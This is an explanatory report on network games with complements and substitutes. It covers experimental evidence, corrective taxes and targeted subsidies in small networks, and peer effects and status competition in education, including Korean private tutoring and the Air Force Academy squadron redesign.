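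In *Contests with Network Externalities*, Boosey and Brown varied the externality directly, rather than by relabelling the action. People competed for a prize, and the winner's neighbours gained or lost too. This changes incentives as well as welfare, because someone who spends more on winning makes her neighbours less likely to win. In theory, a positive externality encourages people to let a neighbour win, while a negative one intensifies competition, especially among people with many links. Behaviour changed in the predicted directions, but people spent considerably more than in equilibrium. Boosey and Brown suggest that some participants enjoyed winning for its own sake.

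### Which equilibrium people choose

In larger groups, people first have to find an equilibrium, and there may be more than one. In *Experimental Games on Networks*, Charness, Feri and colleagues (2014) had groups of five students make yes-or-no choices for 40 rounds, with new positions in each round. One network was a line of five. Another added a link between the second and fourth people in the line, which creates a triangle in the middle.

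The game with substitutes was the best-shot game from the ladder example, with a gain of 100 points and a cost of 50. Everyone in the line gets the gain if the second and fourth people act. This is an equilibrium and gives the group 400 points, the most it can earn. In another equilibrium, the first, third and fifth people act, and the group earns 350.

The students settled on the equilibrium with three people acting. Across the three networks, 87.6% of choices were consistent with it, and the share of groups in which everyone followed it rose from 37% in the first half to 68% in the second. So too many people acted, even though the externality was positive. The same happens in the line of three when the two people at the ends provide a local public good.

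Charness and colleagues explain this choice by what happens when someone makes a mistake. If one of the three fails to act, only she loses, whereas in the better equilibrium, if the second person fails to act, the first loses too. Groups gave up an eighth of their possible earnings but had some protection against each other's mistakes. They also describe a similar result by Rosenkranz and Weitzel (2012), who let people choose how much to contribute in networks of four. Groups often failed to settle on an equilibrium, but when they did, someone who contributed nothing had at least two neighbours who contributed fully.

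In the game with complements, a student earned 50 points if she stayed out, or 33.3 points for each active neighbour if she acted. The only equilibrium in the line is for nobody to act, which gives the group 250 points. If all five acted, the group would earn 267, but the students at the ends would get 33 each and would prefer to stay out. In the two networks without a triangle, 96% of choices were consistent with nobody acting.

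If there is a triangle in the middle, its three members can also act together and earn 67 points each. Groups from three of the four student pools mostly learned to do this. Charness and colleagues call this equilibrium efficient, and it is better than the one in which nobody acts. But the group would earn 333 points if all five acted, compared with 300 if only the triangle did, so activity was too low even when people found the better equilibrium.

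Slight uncertainty about the network undermined coordination. When students knew only that they had a 95% chance of being in the network with the triangle, activity declined over time, and in half of the pools almost nobody was acting by the end. When the chance was 80%, only 4% of students with two neighbours and 15% of those with three were still acting in the last ten rounds.

More links helped people coordinate. In a network of 20 people with 20 links, activity largely died out in two of three sessions. In two networks with 27 links, about nine in ten people with two neighbours acted, as did almost everyone with more. But Zhang and Du, in *Network Effects on Strategic Interactions*, found that people with more neighbours made the socially beneficial choice less often, whether actions were complements or substitutes. The effect of extra links may therefore depend on the payoffs or on how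 the rest of the network is arranged.

### Choosing how much to do

If people can choose any level of effort, it is easier to see whether they come closer to the optimum than theory predicts. Gallo and Yan (2015), in *Efficiency and equilibrium in network games*, tested the standard payoff with complements on 234 Americans recruited online. Gallo and Yan scaled the payoff up so that a person without neighbours would choose an effort of 20. Each group played 40 rounds, with new positions each time.

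In a circle of nine people, with φ at 0.1, the equilibrium is 25 for everyone and the optimum is 33. In the last ten rounds people averaged 29.3, about halfway between. In a wheel, where one person in the centre is linked to all eight people in a ring, the centre averaged 51 and the others 35. The equilibrium is 44 for the centre and 31 for the others, and the optimum is 100 and 66, so these averages were only about a tenth of the way from the equilibrium to the optimum.

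In two larger networks, with 15 and 21 positions, average effort was close to equilibrium in every position. Moving from equilibrium to the optimum would have raised welfare by 108% in the 15-position network and by 61% in the 21-position one. In the circle, where people came much closer to the optimum, the same move would have raised welfare by only 7%. People therefore cooperated most where there was least to gain, perhaps because everyone in the circle was obviously in the same position.

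Even in the circle, the extra effort did not raise welfare, because people's choices varied too much. Each person earns 312.5 points in equilibrium and would have earned about 328 if everyone had chosen 29.3. But choices had a standard deviation of 7.6. If neighbours' choices vary independently, this lowered earnings by about 29 points per person, which is more than the gain from the higher average. Welfare can therefore be well below its maximum even when average effort is close to the optimum.

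*Experimental Evidence on the Relation between Network Centrality and Individual Choice* (Choi, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of payoff in networks of 25 people, with φ at 0.1 or −0.1. A person without neighbours would choose 10, and nobody could choose more than 40. One network had a core of five people, each linked to the other four and to four people on the edge, who had no other links. The table shows average choices in the last ten rounds and the optimum within the limit of 40.

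| | Equilibrium | Average choice | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Complements: core** | 25 | 21.3 | 40 |
| **Complements: edge** | 12.5 | 12.9 | 18 |
| **Substitutes: core** | 4.4 | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| **Substitutes: edge** | 9.6 | 9.5 | 9.8 |

In equilibrium, people in the core do too little with complements and too much with substitutes. In the experiment, they did even less with complements and even more with substitutes, and payoffs were below their equilibrium level in both cases. In a second network, with links placed at random, people did more than in equilibrium with both complements and substitutes, which raised payoffs with complements and lowered them with substitutes.

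Choi and colleagues suggest that people copied high earners in similar positions, since everyone could see all choices and payoffs after each round. In the core with complements, someone who does 1 less than in equilibrium loses 0.5 points, but each of the others in the core loses 2.5. She now earns more than they do, so they may copy her. With substitutes, someone in the core who does slightly more than in equilibrium also harms the others more than herself, and so again earns more than they do. Copying her increases the error, because her choice lowered everyone's payoff in the core, including her own.

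This may not be the whole explanation, because in another treatment, where people could not see each other's payoffs, their choices still varied less with their positions than theory predicts. A later paper by Guo, Choi and colleagues, *Behavioral Attenuation in Networks*, argues that people adjust only partly to their own position and lean towards choices that generally pay well, even when those choices don't suit them.

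### From the laboratory to real networks

Even when partners cooperate, the remaining gap may be larger with complements than with substitutes. Potters and Suetens designed both kinds of game to have the same gap, but feedback usually makes it larger with complements. In the earlier two-person example with φ at ±0.25, if people closed 45% of the gap with complements and 20% with substitutes, the remaining gap would be 1.1 times the externality with complements and 0.53 times with substitutes. These percentages may not apply to other games, and people in the larger networks often closed none of the gap.

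Details that are irrelevant in the theory can also affect cooperation. In *Can the decoy effect increase cooperation in networks?*, Cerrone, Feri and colleagues (2025) added a decoy, an option clearly worse than another, and more people then chose the option it was meant to promote. The effect was strongest in early decisions and weaker in networks than when people decided alone.

The participants in these experiments were mostly strangers playing for small sums. The Tilburg students earned €9.30 on average for less than an hour. Friends and fishing crews may know each other for years, and they can talk, make promises or punish people who let them down. That could help them cooperate, but they may also have grudges or more to gain from cheating. Most of the network experiments also gave people a new position each round, so nobody had to accept a permanently worse position for the good of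 the group. When Choi and colleagues kept positions fixed, choices settled down faster but were not consistently closer to equilibrium.

Experiments also can't show which combination describes a real activity, because the researchers choose the payoffs. They can't easily test the very large gaps that theory predicts when complements are strong, either. In Choi and colleagues' network, the optimal action for the core would have been 450 without the limit, but participants could choose at most 40.

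## Taxes, subsidies and whom to target

A government can bring people to the social optimum by subsidising or taxing each unit of a person's action at a rate equal to the effect on others that she ignores. The right rate usually differs from person to person. In the line network, a single subsidy does almost as well as individual rates when actions are complements, but a single tax does much worse when they are substitutes. Welfare in this section is the sum of the payoffs of the people in the network, with buyers included in one case. It excludes taxes and subsidies because they only transfer money.

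### The corrective payment

At the social optimum, a person's own gain from one more unit and everyone else's gain from it add up to zero. Left to herself, she stops where her own gain alone is zero. If she receives s_i per unit, she stops where her own gain plus s_i is zero, and this is the optimum if:

s_i = (sum of ∂u_j/∂a_i over everyone else), taken at the social optimum

A positive s_i is a subsidy and a negative one is a tax. Economists call both Pigouvian, after Arthur Pigou.

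With the standard payoff, the subsidy per unit, s_i, is φ × (sum of the neighbours' optimal actions). When φ is 0.25, the centre should do 4 and each end 3, so the subsidy is 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 for the centre and 0.25 × 4 = 1 for each end. The centre's best reply is then 1 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 4, its optimal action. When φ is −0.25, the centre should do nothing and each end should do 1. The centre faces a tax of 0.5 per unit, while the ends pay no tax because their only neighbour, the centre, is inactive at the optimum and so isn't harmed.

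The tax or subsidy per unit has to equal a person's effect on others at the optimum, which can be far from her effect today. With complements, another unit by the centre is worth only 0.71 to the ends in equilibrium. If the government paid everyone the value of her current effect for each unit, the centre would go from 1.71 to 2.78 and each end from 1.43 to 2.12. Everyone's effect on her neighbours would then be larger, and if the government kept updating the payments to match, they would approach 1.5 per unit for the centre and 1 for each end. The government could reach the optimum this way by measuring effects between neighbours, without solving for it.

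At the optimum the government pays out 12 in subsidies, while welfare rises by only 1.49, so the programme would do more harm than good if raising the money wasted more than about 12% of it. The government could avoid this problem by paying the centre 1.5 for each unit above 4 and charging her 1.5 for each unit below 4, and treating the ends the same way around a target of 3. Incentives would be the same, but no money would change hands at the optimum. However, the government must know the optimum in advance to set these targets.

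Corrective payments can also end a coordination failure. In the earlier example with S-shaped best replies, the optimum requires subsidies of about 1.59 for the centre and 0.66 for each end. With these subsidies, doing nothing is no longer an equilibrium, and if everyone starts at zero, best replies rise to the optimum.

### One rate for everyone

A government may not know each person's position in the network, or the law may require it to treat everyone alike. The table compares the best single rate with the corrective payments.

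| | Payment per unit (centre, ends) | Actions (centre, ends) | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Complements: no payment** | 0, 0 | 1.71, 1.43 | 3.51 |
| **Complements: best single subsidy** | 1.15, 1.15 | 3.69, 3.08 | 4.92 |
| **Complements: corrective subsidies** | 1.5, 1 | 4, 3 | 5 |
| **Substitutes: no payment** | 0, 0 | 0.57, 0.86 | 0.90 |
| **Substitutes: best single tax** | −0.18, −0.18 | 0.47, 0.71 | 0.94 |
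| **Substitutes: corrective tax** | −0.5, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |

The single subsidy achieves about 95% of the possible gain, and the single tax about 42%. With complements, all three people do too little, so a subsidy for everyone moves each of them in the right direction. With substitutes, the centre does too much and the ends do too little. A tax on everyone discourages the centre, but it also lowers the ends from 0.86 to 0.71, further below the 1 they should do.

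The ranking reverses when the policy targets only one person. With substitutes, a tax on the centre alone achieves the full possible gain, whereas the best subsidy for the centre alone achieves only 46% of it with complements, because most of the missing activity is at the ends.

These percentages are specific to this network. In a triangle everyone is in the same position, so a single rate is exactly right even with substitutes. Careful targeting can also matter with complements when influence runs one way. If the centre influences the ends but they don't influence her, the corrective subsidy is 0.71 for the centre and zero for the ends, and the best single subsidy achieves only 30% of the gain.

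### Splitting a policy into patterns

The contrast between complements and substitutes in the line comes from feedback, which strengthens some combinations of changes and weakens others. Galeotti and colleagues separate these combinations using the network's eigenvectors, the patterns of change that belong to its eigenvalues. The line has three:

| Pattern (end, centre, end) | Eigenvalue λ | Amplification when φ = 0.25 | Amplification when φ = −0.25 |
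|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyone together:** 1, 1.41, 1 | 1.41 | 1.55 | 0.74 |
| **One end against the other:** 1, 0, −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Ends against centre:** 1, −1.41, 1 | −1.41 | 0.74 | 1.55 |

Suppose a policy changes each person's standalone return from a unit of the activity in proportion to one of these patterns. Each round of responses is φλ times as large as the one before, so the total change is the original change multiplied by the amplification, 1/(1 − φλ). Any policy is a mix of the three patterns, and each part works independently of the others.

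Complements amplify changes that move everyone in the same direction. With substitutes, encouraging two neighbours at once is partly wasted, because each one's response discourages the other. Substitutes instead amplify changes that move neighbours in opposite directions.

The same split explains why a single rate does badly with substitutes. As Golub shows, if b is the strength of a pattern in people's standalone gains, its strength in their actions is b/(1 − φλ) in equilibrium and b/(1 − 2φλ) at the optimum. In the line, the pattern in which everyone moves together accounts for 99.9% of the welfare loss with complements, but only 57% with substitutes. The other 43% comes from the pattern in which the ends move opposite to the centre. The corrective tax of 0.5 on the centre combines these two patterns equally, so they add up in the centre and cancel out at the ends. A single rate can't do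 this because it pushes everyone in the same direction.

### A planner with a limited budget

Galeotti and colleagues use these patterns to study how a planner, such as a government or a manager, should spend a limited budget. Before people choose their actions, she can raise or lower each person's standalone gain from the activity, which is initially 1 for everyone in the line. Changing person i's gain by y_i costs y_i², so doubling the change quadruples its cost. She wants to maximise welfare in the resulting equilibrium.

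Raising someone's standalone gain differs from a corrective payment because it provides a real benefit, such as better equipment or training, rather than a transfer. The planner may therefore want to raise that gain even for people who already do too much.

With the standard payoff, equilibrium welfare is half the sum of the squared actions. Each pattern contributes separately to this sum, in proportion to α = 1/(1 − φλ)², the square of its amplification. Let x be the proportion by which the planner strengthens a pattern. Spending slightly more on it brings a gain proportional to α(1 + x) and a cost proportional to μx, where μ is higher when the budget is tighter. Setting the two equal gives:

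x = α / (μ − α)

The planner therefore strengthens the most amplified patterns by the largest proportion. These patterns have the highest eigenvalues when actions are complements and the lowest when they are substitutes. Her spending on a pattern also depends on its initial strength.

For the line with a budget of 0.5, the best plans are:

| | Change for the centre | Change for each end | Share of the gain if everyone gets the same change |
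|---|---|---|---|
| **Complements (φ = 0.25)** | +0.48 | +0.36 | 99% |
| **Substitutes (φ = −0.25)** | −0.22 | +0.47 | 71% |

With substitutes, the planner spends money to make the activity less worthwhile for the centre, because the ends do more when the centre does less. Their model allows negative actions, but the line example doesn't. At this budget the centre already does only 0.04 and can't go below zero, so a much larger budget would require a different plan.

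As the planner's budget grows, her best plan approaches a single pattern. How quickly this happens depends on the network. If the network consists of two communities with few links between them, complements amplify the effect of encouraging one community and discouraging the other almost as much as the effect of encouraging everyone. The planner then has to consider how keen each community was at the start, unless her budget is very large.

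The best target also depends on the form of the cost. Galeotti, Golub and Goyal (2020), in the *Supplement to "Targeting Interventions in Networks"*, prove that if a change of y_i costs y_i instead of y_i², the planner should spend everything on one person. In the line with a small budget, that person is at the centre if actions are complements and at one of the ends if they are substitutes.

Whom to target also depends on the planner's aim. A planner who wanted to maximise activity rather than welfare would target people in proportion to their Katz-Bonacich centrality. Raising welfare can even mean reducing activity. In one of Galeotti and colleagues' examples, a version of the local public good, residents clear snow from their street and the city can clear some too. With a large enough budget, the city clears so much that residents don't need to clear any.

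### Externalities that don't affect incentives

A pure externality changes the corrective payment but not the amplification. In the earlier example with φ at 0.25, where each person in the line loses 0.5 for every unit her neighbours do, the corrective payment changes from a subsidy to a tax of 0.5 on the centre and 0.25 on each end. A single tax of 0.33 still achieves 86% of the possible gain because the actions are still complements.

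The *Supplement* works out the budgeted planner's problem when everyone's links add up to the same total. If the externality depends only on total activity, it changes the planner's formula only for the pattern in which everyone changes by the same amount. In the example of teenage smoking, a planner facing a large enough harm makes a common cut to everyone's incentive to smoke. She also widens existing differences between teenagers, because the formula for the other patterns stays the same and, in this model, differences in smoking raise the sum of the smokers' private payoffs. This widening depends heavily on counting smokers' own enjoyment as a real benefit.

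In the line, the centre has more links than the ends, so a pure externality affects more than one pattern. If each person loses 2 for every unit her neighbours do, a planner with a small budget lowers everyone's standalone gain, and lowers the centre's by 2.25 times as much as each end's. If each person loses only 0.5 per unit, the planner raises the standalone gains, even though people already do too much, because the benefit of a more rewarding activity outweighs the extra harm. A corrective tax can reduce the harm without making the activity itself less rewarding.

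### Getting the sign or the strength wrong

To set corrective payments in advance, a government must know the sign of the externality, the sign and strength of φ, and the network. With the standard payoff, the sign of φ also determines the sign of the externality, so mistakes about φ can be serious. If the government pays subsidies of 1.5 and 1 when φ is really −0.25, welfare in the line falls from 0.90 to −1.78. If it taxes the centre at 0.5 when φ is really 0.25, welfare falls from 3.51 to 2.88.

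Knowing the sign of the externality isn't enough to prevent such losses. In the earlier two-person example with a positive pure externality of 0.5, the right subsidy is 1.25 with complements and 0.25 with substitutes. If the government pays 1.25 and the actions turn out to be substitutes, each person's action rises from 0.8 to 1.8, although 1 would be best, and each person's payoff falls from 0.72 to 0.27. The opposite mistake, paying 0.25 when the actions are complements, is milder because it still achieves 36% of the possible gain.

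The planner with a budget also targets the wrong patterns if she mistakes complements for substitutes, or the reverse. With a budget of 0.5 and the standard payoff, a plan designed for substitutes achieves 46% of the possible gain if actions are complements, and a plan designed for complements achieves 65% if they are substitutes. She does less damage than the government does with its subsidies because most of her spending makes the activity more rewarding, which people value in either case.

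Overestimating φ is dangerous even when the government has the right sign. Suppose φ is 0.25 but the government believes it is 0.3. It then pays 3.43 to the centre and 2.36 to each end, more than twice the right amounts, and welfare falls to 2.41, from 3.51 without any subsidy. If it instead believes φ is 0.2, it still achieves 79% of the possible gain. This is a good reason to start with a small payment and see how people respond. If the government pays only the centre, the ends will do more if the actions are complements and less if they are substitutes.

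### Partial knowledge of the network

Galeotti and colleagues show that a planner who knows the network but not each person's standalone gain can use her best estimates instead. As long as her policy shifts these gains by fixed amounts, the best plan is the same as if the estimates were exact.

Mapping the network is harder, especially if it is large. One approach treats it as a random draw from a graphon, a rule for how strongly any two kinds of people tend to affect each other. In *Stochastic Graphon Games with Interventions* (2025), the best plan for a large network drawn this way is close to the best plan for the graphon, so the planner doesn't need a map of every link. *Low-Rank Graphon Estimation* (2025) considers a planner who has to estimate the graphon from a single network.

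A planner may instead have an imprecise estimate of every link. In *Robust Market Interventions* (2024, revised June 2026), Galeotti, Golub and colleagues study taxes and subsidies for firms that set prices, and count buyers' surplus as well as profits. The errors hide most patterns of interaction but not the strongest ones, whose eigenvalues are much larger than the square root of the number of products. Spending on those patterns also brings the highest return. In one example, products such as tennis rackets and tennis shoes fall into many categories, and buyers who want one category also want the others. With enough categories, the planner can almost certainly raise total surplus by about as much as it spends.

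Firms receive that gain, while buyers end up about as well off as before unless the authority redistributes it. If the market has no such large-scale structure, it may be impossible to find a policy that reliably helps.

The tennis example also shows a limit to the advice to push neighbours in opposite directions when their actions are substitutes. A higher racket price reduces demand for shoes and gives the shoe firm a reason to charge less, so the two prices are strategic substitutes. Yet the authority may do best by subsidising every product, because it cares about how much people buy, and purchases respond most when all prices fall together.

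Jeong, Lim and Shin (2025), in *Robust Intervention in Networks*, take a more pessimistic approach. Their planner knows the average and variance of each link but not how the errors are related, so she prepares for the worst case, in which the errors combine to hurt her plan most. Spreading the budget over many people then doesn't diversify the risk away. With two people, if the more influential person's links are uncertain enough, the planner should move resources to the less influential but more predictable one. Their planner tries to bring outcomes close to a target rather than to maximise welfare, so the result may not apply directly to this report's games with three people in a line.

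A planner can also set a subsidy without a map of the network. In Zhang, Parasnis and Amin's *Intervention by Polling Strategic Agents* (2026), the planner polls one person at a time, follows a few links from that person, and adjusts a subsidy that is the same for everyone. On a co-authorship network of 317,080 researchers, this method came close to the highest possible welfare with at least 316 times fewer exchanges between people than other distributed methods.

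People might lie to get a subsidy that suits them, but if the planner keeps the network hidden, they can't tell whether exaggerating would help, because that depends on how much of their centrality comes from other people. Zhang and colleagues use this uncertainty to encourage honest answers. Their method covers only complements and a single rate for each activity. In the line, a single rate works best with complements. With substitutes, the planner would also need to find out who should do more and who should do less, and people would have a stronger reason to mislead the planner if their answers determined their own rates.

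## Education: usually too little, unless students compete for rank

The usual argument for subsidising education is that everyone studies too little, because friends' efforts at studying are complements and have a positive externality. Either assumption could be wrong. In this section, welfare is the sum of the students' payoffs, except where it also includes their parents or people outside the network.

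In *The Economic Consequences of Social Network Structure*, Jackson, Rogers and Zenou (2016) give two reasons why education is worth more to someone whose friends are educated. Those friends can advise her on how to get the most out of it, and later they can help her find a skilled job. Two communities with few links between them may therefore end up with very different levels of education, even if their members want the same things.

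Both reasons are plausible, but help finding a job less clearly benefits the group. If the number of good jobs is fixed, a student who gets one through a friend takes it from someone else.

### Do friends make each other work harder?

Under the standard payoff, a student's effort equals her Katz-Bonacich centrality, so more central students should do better at school. Calvó-Armengol, Patacchini and Zenou (2009), in *Peer Effects and Social Networks in Education*, tested this with data on the friendships of American adolescents. Students whose centrality was one standard deviation higher performed better at school by about 7% of a standard deviation, which is roughly the difference between the 50th and 53rd percentiles.

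Calvó-Armengol and colleagues controlled for students' observed characteristics and for anything that everyone in a network shares, such as a good school. These controls can't rule out that hard-working students attract more friends, or that they seek each other out within a school. Friends may also have the same teachers. In each case, students' grades would be related even if no student influenced another.

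Comparing students with their classmates doesn't solve the problem. Angrist, in *The Perils of Peer Effects*, points out that some of these comparisons give the same answer whatever the data. Suppose we fit a line that predicts each student's grade from the average grade of her class, including her own. The slope is always 1, even if the grades are random numbers, because in a class whose average is one point higher, students' grades are on average one point higher. If we leave the student out of the average, the slope can vary, but it then measures only how alike classmates are, whatever the cause.

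The US Air Force Academy used to assign first-year students at random to squadrons, about 30 to each, so students could not choose their squadron mates. Squadron mates live in adjacent rooms, eat and study together, and take the same courses and exams as everyone else in their year. Carrell, Sacerdote and West (2013), in *From Natural Variation to Optimal Policy*, used the academy's records to estimate how squadron mates affect grades. For the third of students with the lowest predicted grades, a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of squadron mates with high verbal test scores raised grades by about 0.05 points. Students in the middle third had no measurable gain.

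This is good evidence that able classmates help weaker students, but it isn't direct evidence of complements. A student with high verbal scores might help by explaining things to her room-mate, without either of them working any harder. Carrell and colleagues' equations show that their estimate combines the effect of what classmates were like on arrival with the effect of how well they then do. Only the second creates feedback. If classmates' ability helps but their effort doesn't, paying one student to work more has no social multiplier.

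A better test of complements would change some families' effort and observe how others respond. South Korea came close to this when it restricted hagwons, the private cram schools that many teenagers attend until late at night. Regions introduced curfews of 10 or 11 p.m. in different years. Few poor families sent their children to hagwons that late, so the curfews mainly reduced spending by richer ones. Kim, Tertilt and Yum (2024), in *Status Externalities in Education and Low Birth Rates in Korea*, used the curfews to estimate how poorer families respond when richer ones spend less.

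Kim and colleagues estimate that if the richest 15% of families in a region spend 10% less on private education, the poorer half cut the share of their household spending that goes on it by about half a percentage point, from an average of around 6%. That is a cut of roughly 8%, almost as large as the 10% cut by the rich. However, the estimate is imprecise, and it is no longer statistically significant when they allow for nationwide changes from year to year. Part of the effect might also come from prices, since hagwons may charge less when rich families buy less.

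Some friendships also seem to matter more than others. Patacchini and Rainone compared American students who were friends in two successive survey waves with those who were friends in only one. Both kinds of friendship were related to a student's current grades, but only the lasting ones were related to how much education she eventually got. A programme that briefly puts students together may therefore raise their grades without changing how long they stay in education.

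### When students want to keep in step

Students may also match their friends' effort because they dislike standing out. This makes their efforts complements too, but it changes who should receive a subsidy.

Let m_i be the average action of student i's friends, and b_i what she gets from a unit of work by herself. If friends' work makes hers more productive, her payoff might be:

u_i = b_i a_i − ½a_i² + φ a_i m_i

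In the conformity model, which Ushchev and Zenou (2019) study in *Social Norms in Networks*, she instead loses more the further she is from her friends' average. With suitable scaling, her payoff is:

u_i = b_i a_i − ½(1 − φ)a_i² − ½φ(a_i − m_i)²

Multiplying out the last term turns this into the first payoff minus ½φm_i². The extra term depends only on what her friends do, so it is a pure externality. Her best reply is b_i + φm_i in both models, so we can't distinguish them using data on effort or grades without further assumptions. In *Toward a General Theory of Peer Effects*, Boucher, Rendall and colleagues (2024) develop a model that includes both. An earlier version of the paper shows that the two explanations lead to the same standard equation but have very different policy implications.

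In the conformity model, another unit of work by one of student i's friends changes i's payoff by φ(a_i − m_i), divided by her number of friends. As with the managers who want to match each other's investment, the externality can be positive or negative. It is positive if she works more than her friends' average and negative if she works less, but the actions are complements in both cases.

Suppose φ is 0.25 and the student in the centre of the line is the keenest, with b equal to 1.5 for her and 0.75 for the student at each end.

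| | Centre | Each end |
|---|---|---|
| **Equilibrium in both models** | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| **Optimum if friends' work helps** | 2.87 | 1.83 |
| **Optimum if students want to conform** | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| **Corrective payment if friends' work helps** | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| **Corrective payment if students want to conform** | −0.20 | 0.05 |

If friends' work helps, all three students should work more, and the student in the centre should get the largest subsidy. If students want to conform, the central student should pay a tax, because her hard work makes the other two feel that they are falling short. The students at the ends should get a small subsidy, which keeps their effort at 1.2 when she cuts back. If the government pays the subsidies designed for the first case when students actually want to conform, welfare falls from 2.07 to 1.05.

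If the ends are the keen students instead, with b = 1.5 for each end and 0.75 for the centre, the payments change sign. The centre should get a subsidy of 0.2 and each end should pay a tax of 0.05. In general, Ushchev and Zenou find that the government should subsidise people whose friends are above their own norms and tax people whose friends are below them. It is therefore not always efficient to give the largest subsidies to the most central people.

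When all students are equally keen, nobody deviates from the group, so the equilibrium of the conformity model is optimal even though the social multiplier is still 1.33. Evidence that students raise and lower each other's grades therefore doesn't by itself justify a subsidy.

A tax on the keenest student would be hard to defend in a real school, because the model ignores any benefit of her work to people other than her friends and counts her friends' discomfort at falling behind as a real harm. But rejecting the tax doesn't rule out the possibility that friends put in similar effort because of pressure rather than help. If so, the subsidies in the first model are far too large.

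The average may not be the right norm either, since a student might respond mainly to the friend who works hardest or to the one who works least. Boucher and colleagues estimated a model that allows for this, using data on American adolescents, and found that for many activities the average poorly described what students respond to. If students follow their hardest-working friend, encouraging that friend influences the whole group, but encouraging someone in the middle has no effect on the others.

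### Benefits to people outside the classroom

Much of the case for subsidising education rests on benefits that don't depend on friends. Educated people may make their colleagues more productive and may be less likely to commit crimes.

The evidence on wages is mixed. In *Estimating the Social Return to Higher Education* (2004), Enrico Moretti compared American cities and found that when the share of college graduates in a city rises by one percentage point, wages rise by 1.9% for people who didn't finish high school, 1.6% for high school graduates and 0.4% for college graduates. The effect on college graduates is the smallest, but it is the best evidence of an externality. When graduates become more plentiful, less educated workers become relatively scarce, which raises their wages even without an externality. But it should lower the wages of other graduates, so a rise suggests that graduates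 make each other more productive.

Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Angrist found a much smaller effect in *How Large Are Human-Capital Externalities?* (2000). They used changes in American laws on child labour and school attendance that kept some teenagers in school longer. An extra year of school raised a person's own wages by about 7%, but an extra year of average schooling in a state raised other people's wages by less than 1%, too little to distinguish from zero. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Moretti's result, because the laws affected secondary school and he studied college graduates.

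For secondary school, the effect on crime may matter more. In *The Effect of Education on Crime*, Lance Lochner and Moretti (2004) also used changes in attendance laws, and found that schooling makes men less likely to be arrested or imprisoned. They valued the savings from lower crime, which go mostly to strangers, at 14% to 26% of what a man himself gains from finishing high school.

### When others fall behind

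Some of what a student gains from studying comes at other students' expense. If a university has 100 places, a student who works her way up from 101st to 100th pushes someone else out. The externality is then negative, but students' efforts can still be complements, because a student whose rivals work harder may have to work harder herself to keep her chances of a place.

Suppose two students compete and each has the payoff:

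u_i = ln(a_i − ½a_j) − ½a_i²

Each student cares about how far her work exceeds half of the other's. Her benefit is the logarithm of this gap, so a gain is worth more to her when the gap is small. In equilibrium each does 1.41 units of work, but both would be better off if each did 1, since the extra work puts neither ahead of the other.

Kim and colleagues argue that this happens on a large scale in South Korea. About three quarters of schoolchildren there get some private education, and a family spends on average 9.2% of its income on each child's education, even though most children go to public schools. Korea also has one of the lowest birth rates in the world. In their model, expensive tutoring contributes to this by making each child more costly.

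Parents in the model choose how many children to have and then how much to spend on their education. They get utility ln(h − χH), where h is their own child's human capital, meaning her skills and earning power, and H is the average among the top 15% of children. A higher H makes parents worse off and more willing to spend, so different families' education spending choices are complements with a negative externality. Kim and colleagues chose χ, the strength of the rivalry, so that the model reproduces the response to the curfews and the share of poor families without children.

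Removing the rivalry from the model raised births by 28%, from 1.92 to 2.45 per woman. Education spending as a share of income fell in every income group, by 63% in the poorest fifth of families and by 38% in the richest. In the poorest fifth, the share of families without children fell from 5.2% to 0.2%. Poor families are the most affected because they spend the largest share of their income trying to keep up.

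The curfews provide evidence that parents' spending choices are complements, but not that they harm other families. Poorer families might have spent less because they learn from richer ones which tutoring is worth buying, in which case the externality could be positive. The model excludes this possibility because χ determines both how strongly parents respond to each other and how much they harm each other, just as φ determines both the response and the externality in the standard payoff. The negative sign is therefore an assumption. It is reasonable in Korea, where schools grade students heavily against each other, but the estimated effect on births depends on it.

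Kim and colleagues found that the current generation of parents would be best off with a 22% tax on private education and an allowance of $61 a month for each child until the age of 18. Spending on education would fall by 39%, and births would rise by 11% overall and by 23% in the poorest fifth of families. The gain to parents is worth about 1.2% of their lifetime consumption.

Their children and grandchildren, however, would be worse off on average. In the model, tutoring gives children skills, so cutting it leaves later generations less skilled and with lower incomes. Only parents suffer from the rivalry, and the policy maximises only their welfare. If welfare included future generations, Koreans' spending on tutoring might not be too high by that measure. But Kim and colleagues point out that much of the preparation for entrance exams may only improve test-taking skills, in which case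 children would lose little from having less of it. Later generations could also gain if they cared about their own relative position as much as their parents do.

Kim and colleagues also tried a version in which parents care about getting their children into college, which becomes harder as other children become more skilled. The best tax rate rises to 36%. A tax alone still reduces spending on education but no longer raises births, because it makes education more expensive for parents while weakening the competition. If the problem is a shortage of college places, creating more might work better than a tax. But almost 70% of young Koreans already have a college education, so the shortage may be of places at elite universities. Adding places there could make those universities less exclusive without ending competition for the best places.

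In 1980 the Korean government took a stronger measure than a tax by banning hagwons and private tutoring, but the ban was later declared unconstitutional.

### Putting weak students with strong ones

If classmates affect each other, a school could try to raise grades by regrouping students instead of paying them to work. Regrouping can raise the average grade only if some students benefit more from able classmates than others do. If the effect of classmates depends only on their average ability, moving an able student from one class to another helps the second class exactly as much as it hurts the first.

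The Air Force Academy seemed to be such a case, because the weakest third of students gained from classmates with high verbal scores and the middle third did not. Its leaders wanted fewer students on academic probation, so they let Carrell and colleagues redesign the squadrons for students entering in 2007 and 2008. Half the students went into squadrons at random, as before. For the other half, a computer program placed weak students with as many high scorers as possible. To make room, it moved many middling students into squadrons of their own.

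| | Predicted change in grade points | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| **Weakest third** | +0.053 | −0.061 |
| **Middle third** | +0.016 | +0.082 |
| **Strongest third** | +0.003 | −0.012 |

The policy lowered the grades of the students it was designed to help by roughly a tenth of a standard deviation, about as much as it had been expected to raise them. Students in the middle third, whom the designers expected to be largely unaffected, did better. The changes for the strongest third and for all students on average were too small to distinguish from zero.

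Bad luck is unlikely to explain the fall in the weak students' grades. Their grades fell in only 39 of 1,000 simulations based on the original estimates, and the fall was statistically significant in only one. The original estimates also held in the squadrons where students were still assigned at random, so classmates continued to affect grades.

The students had instead chosen different friends. Carrell and colleagues later asked them whom they had studied with. Among weak students, the share of study partners who were also weak was 17 percentage points higher in the redesigned squadrons than in the random ones. About 12 points of this would have occurred even if students had picked partners at random, because the redesigned squadrons contained more weak students. The rest came from weak students seeking each other out. They also chose strong room-mates less often than they would have by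 picking at random. Only about a quarter of students answered the survey, but the room-mate data didn't depend on it.

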